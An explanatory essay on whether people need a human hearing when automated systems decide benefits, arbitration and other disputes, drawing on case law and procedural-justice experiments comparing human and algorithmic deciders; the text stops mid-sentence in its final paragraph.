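# The value of being heard by a human in disputes settled by automated systems

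## What does it mean to be heard when a machine decides?

The right to be heard is one of the oldest rules of legal procedure. It requires an authority to let a person put their side before deciding against them. Automation has made this rule harder to apply. Government agencies use software to check and stop benefit payments, online platforms use it to remove posts, and arbitration bodies have begun to use it to draft awards, the binding decisions that end a private dispute. In many of these systems, nobody listens to the person affected before the decision takes effect, and sometimes nobody does afterwards. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have all asked whether this matters and whether the listener must be human, but they often mean different things by "heard".

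### A stopped benefit

Joan Pruitt, an invented claimant, lost her job in January and receives a monthly housing benefit for people without earnings. One night a computer at the benefits office compares her file with the tax authority's wage records. Her file lists no earnings since January, but the wage records show that a company paid her $1,400 in March. The program registers a mismatch, stops her April payment and notifies her by letter that her circumstances have changed.

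The $1,400 was overtime Joan had worked the previous autumn, which her old employer paid late. Under the rules of this imaginary scheme, wages count in the month when a person earned them, so she was entitled to the benefit all along. Both records are accurate. The wage record has the date of the payment but no field for the date of the work, and the benefit file contains Joan's true statement that she has no job. The date of the work would settle the matter, but Joan knows it and neither computer has it. Real agencies have cut benefits over similar mismatches.

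When Joan complains that nobody heard her, she could mean that she had no chance to speak, that no human listened, or that no human made the decision. A process can provide some of these without the others. A web form with a free-text box gives her a chance to speak even if no one reads what she types. A call-centre worker may listen sympathetically for half an hour but have no power to restart the payment. An official may decide her case personally from the two printouts without hearing from her.

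Voice is the chance to state one's views and evidence, before or after a decision, whether or not it changes the result. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) call it simply "input" in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*. A hearing is more than voice because the person affected by a decision can put their case, in speech or in writing, to someone or something that must take it into account. In a human hearing, a human with power over the outcome listens to the person or reads their own words, and can respond. The call centre therefore gives Joan voice and a human listener, but not a human hearing.

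Even before automated systems, the person who listened to someone's case was not always the person who decided it. New York City once let welfare recipients talk to a caseworker before it stopped their payments, but they could not appear before the official who made the final decision on their eligibility. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this made the procedure unconstitutional, partly because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient and so could not safely be left to present the recipient's side.

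### Five arrangements

An agency that uses a machine can fit Joan into the process in several ways.

| Arrangement | Can Joan put her case? | Does a human with power over the outcome listen? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | No | No | The machine |
| Machine hearing | Yes, to the machine | No | The machine |
| Machine draft, human signature | Usually, in writing | Only if the signer reads her own words | Formally a human |
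| Machine first, human on appeal | Yes, once the machine has decided | Yes, if she appeals | The machine, then a human |
| Human hearing | Yes | Yes | A human |

With no hearing, Joan gets a letter and her payment doesn't arrive. In a machine hearing, she can explain the overtime, and the program may accept her explanation and restart the benefit within minutes, though no official ever learns of it. In both cases the decision is solely automated, which means that no human plays a meaningful part in it.

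A decision that a program drafts and a human signs is harder to classify. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers arbitrations, already runs such a service. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes its use in construction disputes argued on documents alone, and the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial disputes as well. Both sides must opt in. They submit their documents and check the program's summary of their case. The program then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The parties never see the draft. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) connects the summary check with a familiar complaint, that the judge or arbitrator did not properly understand a party's evidence or arguments. Parties to this service can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the award,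 which Joan could not do if an official decided from her file.

Whether the parties also get a human hearing depends on what the arbitrator reads. An arbitrator who reads the parties' own submissions and tests the machine's draft against them has heard the parties in writing. If the arbitrator reads only the summary and the draft, finds them sensible and signs, a human has checked the machine's work, but only the machine has heard the parties. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. A Canadian decision has already set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the problem of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring mistakes.

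If the machine decides first, Joan can still get a full human hearing, but she gets it late. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard. An appeal protects Joan only if she understands the letter, knows she can appeal and manages to do so while she is short of rent. New York offered welfare recipients a full hearing after their payments had stopped, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too late for people who depended on the money. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that until the hearing was over, the government would have to keep paying some people money it did not owe them.

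### Machines that match and machines that converse

A machine hearing can be a sham or something substantial, depending largely on the kind of machine. The program that stopped Joan's benefit is a rule-based data match. It links records in two tables by an identifier such as a social security number, then applies a rule that somebody wrote in advance: if recorded wages exceed declared wages by more than a set amount, stop the payment. It cannot use an explanation such as "that was last autumn's overtime". If Joan typed those words into a box on the website, the match would still run the same way the next month.

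Some agencies and researchers use statistical models instead. Such a model estimates from past cases how strongly each recorded fact is associated with a given result, then turns the facts about Joan into a score. It is more flexible than a fixed rule, but it too uses only the kinds of fact its designers chose.

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text how to reply in writing. Given Joan's file and the scheme's rules, it can ask when she did the work, read the employer's letter, question a date that does not fit and explain its conclusion in ordinary sentences. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that current models can explain why an agency has refused a claim if they have the case record, the criteria and the findings that led to the refusal. But being able to talk to such a program does not guarantee Joan a hearing. If the agency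 uses a language model only to answer questions on its website and leaves the data match in charge of payments, she can talk for an hour to a program that, for practical purposes, understands her well, and nothing she says will affect the decision to stop her money.

Most of the early research on how people react to machine deciders concerns machines that calculate rather than converse. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, report an experiment from September 2020 in which 1,710 Americans each read a short story about a legal decision. When the decider was a machine, the story described an algorithm using "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques". If that machine held a hearing, the man in the story spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm but did not question or answer him. Chen and colleagues also doubted how well machines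 understand language, citing a 2017 test in which distracting text cut the reading accuracy of some programs from over 75 percent to 7 percent. Those programs were far weaker than today's language models, so findings from this period may not apply to a machine that can hold a conversation.

### The other side must be heard

Lawyers know the rule by the Latin maxim *audi alteram partem*, which *Why Do We Have Rules of Procedural Fairness?* (Edelman, 2015) translates as "let the other side be heard". Edelman, an Australian judge, pairs it with a second rule, that no one should be a judge in their own cause. The maxim is so general that, as Edelman points out, it leaves open whether a particular case needs an oral hearing, and even whether the person who hears the case must also decide it.

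Being heard requires some possibility of persuading whoever is listening. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a decider who has already made up their mind cannot give a fair hearing, however patiently they listen. A machine might meet this condition even where a human official fails it, for example by nodding while Joan talks and then restarting or stopping her benefits out of habit.

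Suttle and Lillis tested whether language models acting as judges respond to the arguments they are given. They took fifteen appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, and had four language models write arguments for each side. They then gave pairs of opposing arguments to twenty different set-ups of language models acting as judge. They assigned the advocate models to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would have let each advocate win about half the time. None of the twenty did. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and over 90 percent of the time.

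So what the parties write does affect these models' decisions. The top of that range is also worrying, because a judge that sides with the better advocate nine times in ten is rewarding skill, and Joan, writing alone, is unlikely to be the better advocate. Her case is also much simpler than the ones in the experiment. It depends on the date of some overtime, whereas those were contested questions of law with no agreed answer, where argument can make the most difference.

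Critics of robot judges would reply that changing a decision in response to text is a poor substitute for listening. The Nation (2026) objects that such judges compute rather than deliberate. Chen and colleagues cite a related view from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that adjudication is distinctive because the affected person takes part in it by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. On this view, automated adjudication would be a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines cannot respond to reasons. The disagreement is about what counts as responding to a reason. Current language models qualify if it is enough that a better argument makes a favourable decision more likely. But if the decider must also grasp what the argument means to the person making it, counting wins and losses cannot answer the objection.

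### Speech and writing

The maxim doesn't require speech. A person can be heard in writing, and some people do better that way because they can take their time, ask a friend to check the letter and attach evidence. But many agencies decide on documents alone, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons why this serves welfare claimants badly. Most claimants lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. It is also hard to judge from writing whether someone is telling the truth. And a person who writes cannot adapt the argument to the points the decision-maker seems to think important.

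That last reason matters most for Joan. Her letter told her that her circumstances had changed, which is no help at all, and she might well reply with two pages about her rent and her search for work. She does not know that everything depends on when she did the overtime. In conversation an official would ask, and the matter would be over in a minute. (The Court also required notice that sets out the reasons for stopping a benefit, since nobody can answer a case that they have not seen.)

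The Court was comparing a letter with a meeting, so it credited speech with an advantage that comes from being able to ask and answer questions. People can now do that in writing, through a typed chat with an official or a language model. They can also speak without any such exchange, as the man in the experiment by Chen and colleagues did.

### Feeling heard and being heard

Procedural justice is the fairness of the way a decision is reached, apart from its result. Writers use the term both for how fair the procedure is and for how fair it feels. These can differ, since Joan might leave a meeting satisfied although the official had decided beforehand, or furious although the official did everything properly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* uses the term for the actual procedure, which must let the people affected understand the grounds of a decision and give them a meaningful opportunity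 to contest it. Psychologists usually mean the feeling. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) investigates the criteria by which citizens judge whether they were treated fairly, and Tyler and Meares (2014) separate such judgments from the objective features of a legal system. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that research since the 1970s has found that people care a great deal about how an authority reaches its decision.

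Still, a procedure can feel more or less fair than it is. Edelman imagines a trial so secret that no outsider will ever learn what happened. The judge reads the papers beforehand and discovers that the key prosecution witness is the judge's own spouse. The public could never feel that the trial was unfair, yet Edelman suggests that any judge would step aside. With machines, the more pressing danger is that an agency could give its program a warmer manner, have it thank Joan for sharing her story, and raise her sense of fairness without changing what the program takes into account.

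### Two reasons to value a hearing

The instrumental value of a hearing is that it helps produce a better or more accurate decision. Joan knows something the records leave out, so a decider who hears from her is more likely to get her case right. Suttle and Lillis trace this reason for a hearing to the classical roots of the maxim, and contrast it with the modern habit of treating a hearing as something each party is owed as a matter of fairness.

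The relational value of a hearing is its worth as a sign of respect and standing, whatever the decision. A hearing gives a person recognition by treating them as someone whose account of events matters. Edelman illustrates this with a remark by the eighteenth-century English judge Fortescue that even God did not sentence Adam before calling on him to make his defence. An omniscient judge learns nothing from a defence, so if God was right to ask for one, it was for some reason other than accuracy.

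English courts have divided along the same line. The authorities returned a prisoner named Osborn to prison on the day of his release for allegedly breaching his curfew, and the parole board refused his request for an oral hearing. Edelman recounts that the Court of Appeal stressed how useful an oral procedure is in resolving the issues before the board. In 2013 the Supreme Court thought this too narrow and held that a fair procedure also pays "due respect to persons whose rights are significantly affected".

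In Joan's case both reasons favour a hearing. They would differ in strength if the invented scheme instead counted wages in the month when the employer pays them. Joan's explanation would still be true, but it would no longer help her. A hearing would then have little instrumental value beyond the chance of revealing some other mistake. That chance matters because the law, as the English judge Robert Megarry put it in a passage that Edelman quotes, is strewn with "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". The hearing would lose much less of its relational value, because the office would still be taking away the money for Joan's rent and she would still have something to say about it.

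## Why do people value a hearing that does not change the result?

Joan may want to explain the overtime even if, under the rule, her explanation can't change the result. Psychologists have studied this desire to be heard since the 1970s, mostly by letting some people speak before a decision, keeping others silent, and then asking both groups how fair the procedure was. Those who could speak usually rate it as fairer. The reason is harder to find, because people who hope to win and people who want respect will both ask for a hearing.

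### Control over the evidence

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research with the experiments in their book *Procedural Justice* (1975). According to Diamond and Zeisel's review of the book, Thibaut and Walker wanted to find out whether justice is better served by the adversary trial of English-speaking countries, in which each side presents its own case, or the inquisitorial trial of continental Europe, in which an official gathers the evidence.

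In one study, American students imagined a conflict and compared ways of settling it. The researchers described each procedure without words like "lawyer" or "judge". A strong majority chose the adversary procedure as the fairest. MacCoun reports that later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so the students were probably not just choosing what they knew.

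Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by distinguishing decision control, the power to settle the result, from process control, the power to shape the evidence and arguments. Two people who bargain with each other have both. At an adversary trial they give up the decision but keep control of the evidence, and before an inquisitor they lose both. People who have to give up the decision therefore hold on to control of the evidence as the next best way to get what they want. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, summarises the claim as saying that a procedure seems fair when disputants can voice their concerns in an effort to influence the outcome.

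This account is instrumental, like the lawyers', but the motive is more selfish. Lawyers who defend hearings as a route to accuracy want the right decision, whereas the disputants Thibaut and Walker describe want a favourable one. These aims can conflict. In Thibaut and Walker's experiments, the decision-maker received a more slanted set of facts when each party had a representative than when a neutral third party assembled the evidence.

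The effect is usually called "voice", a word the psychologist Robert Folger borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman in a 1977 experiment on pay. Folger later argued that people resent a bad result most when they can easily imagine a better one and see no good reason why they didn't get it. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes a 1983 test of this idea, in which 60 students lost out after an experimenter changed the rules. The students differed in whether they believed they would have done better under the old rules and whether they heard a good explanation for the change. Those who believed they would have done better and heard no good explanation were the most angry and resentful. A hearing might work in the same way as the explanation, by making a loss look justified, even if it doesn't improve the speaker's chances.

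### A sign of standing

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler moved further from Thibaut and Walker in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). Their account, which they later developed into the relational model of authority, begins with people's dependence on groups and on those who run them. This dependence is risky because an authority may neglect or exclude someone, and nobody can observe its intentions directly. People therefore look for evidence of those intentions in how the authority treats them. According to Lind and Tyler, people consider whether the authority is neutral, whether they can trust its motives, and whether it treats them as full members of the group. On this view, an official who listens to Joan gives her information about her standing in the group, which is worth having whatever happens to her rent.

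MacCoun recounts a case in which a lawyer was allowed to speak but was not treated with respect. Members of the Los Angeles City Council, dressed for their Hawaiian Shirt Day, visibly ignored the lawyer's presentation and then ruled against the lawyer's client, a strip club owner. An appeals court held that the city's residents had a right to "courteous treatment".

If people read procedures for signs of their standing in a group, procedures should matter more to them when they care about belonging to it. Several studies support this. In one survey, union members of various ethnic backgrounds were generally more willing to accept their supervisor's decisions if they thought the supervisor's procedures were fair, except those who identified strongly with their own minority and weakly with American society. Suspicion of bias also affects how people react to a refusal to hear them. In one of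 two experiments in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005), participants reacted worst when the experimenter and another participant both came from a different group and the experimenter let only the other participant speak.

### Speaking after the decision

The instrumental and relational accounts make different predictions about a person who speaks when it is too late to change anything. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested these predictions in a 1990 experiment in which the experimenter set the workload for a task that 179 students were to do.

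The researchers assigned the students at random to one of three conditions. In the first, the experimenter gave them no chance to say what workload would be reasonable. In the second, the experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative, invited their views, and then announced a final schedule closer to what they wanted. In the third, the experimenter announced the schedule, told them it was final, and only then invited their comments. After listening, the experimenter calmly repeated the original decision.

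The students who could not speak gave the lowest fairness ratings. Those who spoke after the decision rated the procedure as significantly fairer, and those who spoke before it gave the highest ratings. The ratings from students who spoke after the decision are hard to reconcile with Thibaut and Walker's account. If people valued speaking only for its effect on the result, speaking about a final decision should have added nothing. The relational account does not fully explain the ratings either, because the experimenter listened to both groups of speakers, yet students thought the procedure was fairer when they could still influence the decision.

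Two details weaken these conclusions. The students who spoke too late also reported feeling more control than the silent ones, although the experimenter had just told them they had none, so some of them may have valued an influence they only imagined. For the students who spoke first, the schedule changed in their favor, so their higher ratings may partly reflect pleasure at getting a lighter workload.

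Hildreth and colleagues studied imagined influence by asking people how likely they thought they were to win. They had 129 students list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would receive $5 each. Some students then wrote about why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter told the others that participants normally had this opportunity but that today they would write about their home towns instead. The students who made a case for themselves became more confident of winning, although half the students would lose whatever anyone wrote. They also rated the procedure fairer, at 6.88 on an eight-point scale, compared with 6.48 for the others.

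Voice did raise the students' hopes of winning, which fits Thibaut and Walker's account. But the students who expected to win were hardly more likely than the rest to call the procedure fair. The correlation between the two answers was 0.035, where 0 would mean no relation, so hope of winning could not explain why voice made the procedure seem fairer.

In a second experiment, with 355 people, Hildreth and colleagues also asked participants how valued they felt and whether the experimenter cared about their well-being. These answers did help to explain why people who had voice gave higher fairness ratings than people who were openly refused it. This supports Lind and Tyler, but the two measures may overlap too much for one to explain the other, because someone who has just said that the experimenter cares about them is unlikely to then say that the experimenter treated them unfairly. Voice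 also had a modest effect, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in fairness ratings in each experiment.

### Missing what one expected

In the second experiment, one group wrote about their home towns and never learned that participants could make a case for themselves. Their average fairness rating was 6.28, compared with 6.58 for people who had voice and 6.09 for people whom the experimenter openly refused. The difference between the two groups without voice could have been due to chance, but the openly refused group felt significantly less valued. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that people who do not expect voice may hardly notice its absence.

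In 1999, the Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos found that voice has a weaker effect when nobody draws attention to the lack of it. To explain such findings, he and Lind proposed that people are uncertain whether an authority will treat them well, so they use the procedure as a clue, and rely on it less when they have better clues. In laboratory experiments, voice mattered less to people who already knew whether they could trust the authority, who knew what others had received, or who learned the result before the procedure.

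The last of these conditions resembles Joan's position, because the letter about her April payment arrives before any hearing. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, a late hearing may do less for her sense of fairness than an early one, apart from the missed rent. MacCoun cautions that nobody knew how often such conditions occur in ordinary life. The findings about expectations also suggest that people may complain less once they are used to deciders that do not listen, and an agency could mistake this for an improvement in its procedures.

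People may also want the opportunity to speak without wanting to use it. Avery (2000), in *Action or opportunity*, tested this with 100 undergraduates, varying whether they could speak and how much difference speaking would make. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but whether they spoke did not. Their beliefs about how useful speaking would be helped predict whether they spoke. An agency that gets few requests for hearings should not conclude that people wouldn't mind losing the right to one.

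### When the result is bad

A fair procedure seems to matter most to people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld gathered results from 45 independent samples, including litigants, people who had lost their jobs and students in laboratories. The fairness of the procedure usually made a large difference to people's reactions when the result was bad and a smaller one when it was good. People reacted worst when an unfair procedure led to a bad result.

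In a 1993 experiment, 102 students did a clerical task and received either fair pay or too little. The experimenter also varied how well founded the method of setting their pay was and how considerately they were treated. The students then had a chance to take money that was not theirs. Those who were underpaid through a poor procedure stole the most.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld found four theories that could explain the pattern, including Thibaut and Walker's theory and the relational theory. In Thibaut and Walker's theory, a loser who trusts the procedure can expect to do better next time. In the relational theory, a loser who was treated with respect has at least kept their standing. The pattern shows that losers benefit most from a fair procedure, but it cannot show why, because all four theories fit it.

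The effect is not universal either. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate its average size, because the studies measured such different reactions, and they list several studies in which the effect was absent or reversed. Among 69 students who had just received exam results, the pattern was reversed for self-esteem. This makes sense, because students who fail can blame the marking only if it was unfair. A fair hearing may reconcile people to the authority but still make them feel worse about themselves.

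### People with real cases

People also want to be heard in lawsuits, where more is at stake than the $5 in the creativity contest. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its crowded courts by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration. The hearings were compulsory, simple and informal, and either side could reject the result and go to trial. MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the programme, reports that it slowed cases down. The share of such cases that the parties settled privately fell from 92 percent to 45 percent, because many now went to an arbitration hearing instead. When the researchers asked litigants about their motives, the most common answer was to "tell my side of the story", which both plaintiffs and defendants rated as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

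MacCoun concludes that people were "voting with their feet" for a hearing that a private settlement could not give them. The survey is better evidence for this than the fall in settlements, which could also have happened because a cheap hearing gave each side a reason to hold out for a better deal.

In a later study, Lind and three co-authors examined what predicted whether litigants accepted the award after the hearing. They combined data from compulsory, non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine states. On a common scale, the influence of the litigant's view of the procedure was 0.47, and that of the size of the award was 0.20. Another team studied people involved in injury claims in three counties and found that litigants' sense of having been treated with dignity explained more of their satisfaction with the outcome than the length of the case or its cost to them did.

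Dismissed workers show a similar pattern. In a survey of 996 people who had been fired or laid off, how they were treated during the dismissal was the strongest predictor of whether they sued, stronger than the amount they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure workers felt they were treated honestly and respectfully.

In all these studies, people reported how other people had treated them, and nobody was randomly assigned to good or bad treatment. Someone inclined to accept an award may remember the arbitrator kindly, and someone who has decided to sue may remember the dismissal as brutal. The researchers who studied dismissals interviewed workers again four months later and concluded that the bad treatment was more likely a cause of the lawsuits than an effect. But repeated interviews cannot rule out a third factor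 behind both, such as a suspicious temperament. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised this objection in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), a review largely about policing. They accepted that people who report fair treatment are more likely to obey the law, but found little evidence that changing how officials treat people changes whether they obey. The laboratory experiments show that voice can raise fairness ratings, but there is weaker evidence that it causes litigants to accept their losses.

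### When only the result seems to matter

Some people with a lot at stake appear to care little about procedure. *It Depends on the Outcome* (Jenness and Calavita, 2018) reports interviews with 120 randomly chosen men in three California prisons, who described 217 formal complaints about matters such as medical care, discipline and lost property. Prison officials decide such complaints and grant very few. Of the 15,836 that reached the final level of review in 2005–2006, officials fully granted 0.2 percent.

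Jenness and Calavita checked whether each prisoner had received a hearing, an interview and notice of the result. Receiving more of these was not significantly related to a prisoner's satisfaction with the outcome, but winning was. Interviewers asked the men about the result of a complaint and then about how it had been handled, and many thought the second question foolish. One, whose complaint had failed, laughed and said he felt "the same way" about both. Only 10 percent said they had complained to get something off their chest. Winning was also more strongly linked to satisfaction in medical and disciplinary complaints, which could affect a man's health or release date, than in other complaints.

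This seriously challenges generalising from car-accident claims to people who depend on an authority for their basic needs. Benefit claimants may have more in common with the prisoners. Still, the study probably understates the importance of procedure, because its checklist records whether an interview took place but not whether anyone listened. It also measures satisfaction with the outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that this generally depends more on results than on procedures, while procedures matter more for people's opinion of the institution.

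The study's numbers also fit badly with one of its most striking claims, that even men who were satisfied with the handling of a denied complaint were unlikely to be satisfied with the outcome. Jenness and Calavita give a figure of 25.9 percent for this. There were 135 denied complaints, and the man was dissatisfied with both the handling and the outcome in 60 percent of them. The strong association they report between the two answers is possible only if the 25.9 percent is a share of all 135. That makes 35 complaints where he was satisfied with both, 81 where he was satisfied with neither, and 19 mixed. Even if every mixed case was a man who liked the handling but not the outcome, about two-thirds of those who liked the handling (35 of 54) were satisfied with the outcome too. Some may have won part of what they asked for, but the figures do not show that good handling does not matter once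 a complaint is denied.

### Hearings that pacify

Other critics worry that procedure matters too much to people. If people accept bad results more readily after a hearing, an authority can give them hearings instead of better results. Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that when employees' interests conflict with their employer's, the employer could give them a limited say to win their loyalty. Craig Haney later argued that the American preoccupation with due process draws attention away from large and lasting inequalities. Both arguments draw on the Marxist idea of false consciousness, in which institutions keep people from seeing how badly the system serves them.

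MacCoun takes the objection seriously and gives an example. At a settlement conference, the lawyers in an injury case had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the plaintiff would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and the company's adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

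Defenders reply that it is presumptuous to tell people they are wrong about what they value. The woman in the witness chair may have wanted to tell her story to a judge more than she wanted a larger payment, as many of the New Jersey litigants did. Many of the studies also concern disputes between two private people, where there is no claim against the authority for a hearing to deflect. And respectful treatment does not always placate people. A 2014 book on police stops, which Jenness and Calavita cite, found that politeness did not make an otherwise offensive stop seem fair to African American drivers.

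It is hard to say what people really want from a procedure, because their answers change. Tyler and two colleagues found in 1999 that people choosing a procedure in advance preferred the one most likely to get them the best result, but once they knew the result, they judged the procedure by how they had been treated. Experience may have taught them what matters, or they may have been consoling themselves after a loss. MacCoun proposes a test that compares what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does, which avoids having to decide what their true interests are. The woman in the courtroom passes if she understood that the terms were already agreed, but not if she thought her testimony might alter them.

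By that test, an authority should tell people plainly when a hearing can no longer change the result. Even this may not be enough, since the students in the 1990 experiment felt more in control after speaking about a schedule they had just been told was final. Lind, Kanfer and Earley warned, based on that experiment, that an authority that hides how little a hearing can change would probably find it even easier to make an unfair procedure feel fair.

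## Can a machine make people feel fairly heard?

In the studies of voice described so far, the listener was a human, whether an experimenter, an arbitrator or a prison official. Newer experiments put a machine in that role. The two explanations of why people want a hearing suggest different results. If Joan wants to influence the decision, a machine that takes her explanation into account should work about as well as an official. If she wants a sign of her standing among other people, it is less clear what a machine could give her, because it isn't one of them.

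### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen and colleagues directly compared human and machine hearings using stories in which a man named John Smith always loses. In one, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudged lens. In another, he is denied bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller died of a heart attack while Smith was robbing the bank.

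Each respondent read one story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the decider's reasoning. In the versions with understandable reasoning, the decider used a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted. Respondents then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

The 1,710 respondents rated procedures 0.466 points lower for fairness when an algorithm decided instead of a human. This difference is the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points, and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.305. The gap was about the same size in all three stories, which is surprising because the refund depended on a smudge, while sentencing calls for moral judgement and put ten years of John's life at stake.

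In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. This time the algorithm lowered fairness ratings by 0.578 points, while a hearing raised them by 0.287 and understandable reasoning by 0.295. They also report the average rating for each combination of decider and hearing.

| Who decides on bail | Without a hearing | With a hearing |
|---|---|---|
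| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Without a hearing, the algorithm scores 0.52 points below the human. Letting John speak to the algorithm raises its score by 0.23 points, which closes less than half of that gap. When both hold a hearing, the algorithm scores 0.65 points below the human.

Understandable reasoning can make up the rest. Its 0.295 points and the hearing's 0.287 add up to 0.582, almost exactly what the algorithm lost. Chen and colleagues accordingly found no significant difference between an algorithm that offered both and a human who offered neither, a result they call "algorithmic offsetting". How reassuring this is depends on what the machine replaces. If an agency's officials now decide from printouts, for reasons nobody can follow, these figures suggest that people would find a machine that held hearings and gave understandable reasons about as fair. But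 an agency that already holds human hearings would lose more than half a point in perceived fairness by handing them to a machine.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that a hearing adds about as much to the fairness of a machine's decision as to a human's, but both of their experiments found a smaller benefit with the machine. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.36 points when a human decided and by 0.23 when an algorithm did. In the smaller one, the increases were 0.47 and 0.13. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but their average, weighted by precision, is about 0.17 points, right at the border of significance. People seem to value a hearing before a machine, but perhaps less than one before a human.

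The respondents were also judging a stranger's case. They had nothing at stake and never spoke to the algorithm, so they had to imagine what John's hearing would be like. In the story, the algorithm could evaluate his "credibility and emotions", but a reader in 2021 might reasonably have doubted this, since the machine never replied to John.

The gap has persisted even though chatbots are now familiar. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate a legal decision and varied who participants were told had made it. People rated the decision as significantly less fair when they thought it came from an AI judge, but not when they thought a human and an AI had made it together. These participants, too, only read about a decision and did not argue a case before a machine that could answer them.

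### Accuracy or understanding?

To find out why people rate machines lower, Chen and colleagues also asked the respondents in the bail experiment whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments, whether the decider understood his perspective, whether it considered all the relevant facts, and how often they thought it decided correctly.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate belief. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole fairness gap, people who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate would also think them equally fair. By this estimate, accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3 percent, understanding for 12.0 percent and voice for only 2.0 percent. Chen and colleagues infer that people object to machines mainly on "hard" grounds such as accuracy,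 and that the gap could close, or even reverse, where machines prove better at deciding.

Voice may matter a good deal to how fair a procedure seems, as the 0.287 points for a hearing suggest. The 2 percent is small because the researchers gave John a hearing in about half the stories about a human and half the stories about an algorithm, so a difference in voice could not explain much of the gap.

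The line between hard and soft grounds is also blurry. Joan complains that nobody considered when she did the overtime. This is equally a complaint that the agency was not thorough and that nobody heard her.

A more basic problem, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could randomly assign the decider but not people's beliefs about it. Someone who simply dislikes robot judges may call them unfair, inaccurate and careless, and the analysis would wrongly treat the beliefs about inaccuracy and carelessness as causes of the unfairness rating. The researchers adjusted for each person's trust in legal authorities, but they could not check whether some other attitude influenced all the answers. Respondents also rated fairness before answering the other questions, so they may have made those answers match their rating.

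### Reasons for a refusal

Understandable reasoning improved the algorithm's perceived fairness as much as a hearing did. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied what kind of reasons help, using decisions much like those of a benefits office. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official refusals. An Afghan asylum seeker had asked to move closer to his sister, a mother had wanted a place for her daughter in a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate had applied for a master's course in psychology. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others saw letters stating that the decision was entirely automated.

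The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some mentioned only the "applicable regulations", and some set out the general rule. The most specific letters added a reason about the applicant's own case. The mother, for instance, learned either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

When the letter gave no reason or only a general one, people rated automated decisions more than 0.47 points less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale. When it gave a reason specific to the applicant's case, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. The gap almost vanished for the university place but remained between 0.26 and 0.36 points for the daycare place. Specific reasons also made human decisions seem fairer, but by less.

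Nobody in these letters had a hearing, so the experiment cannot show that good reasons would replace a hearing. It does suggest that people dislike a machine's decision partly because they get the impression that the machine never looked at their case. Joan's letter, which mentioned a change in her circumstances, was similar to the one about "applicable regulations". If her letter had mentioned the payment in March, it would probably have seemed fairer, and she would have known what she needed to explain.

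However, one of these benefits can occur without the other. The sentence about "applicable regulations" gave applicants no useful information, yet it raised fairness ratings by 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones. An agency could therefore improve its fairness ratings without helping applicants challenge its decisions.

### Choosing how to be judged

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States which hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by themselves. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary systems and chose one from each pair. The researchers independently varied six features: who decided, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, whether it explained its decisions, whether applicants could ask for a human evaluation from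 the start, whether a human would review a rejection, and whether an independent body checked the system for bias.

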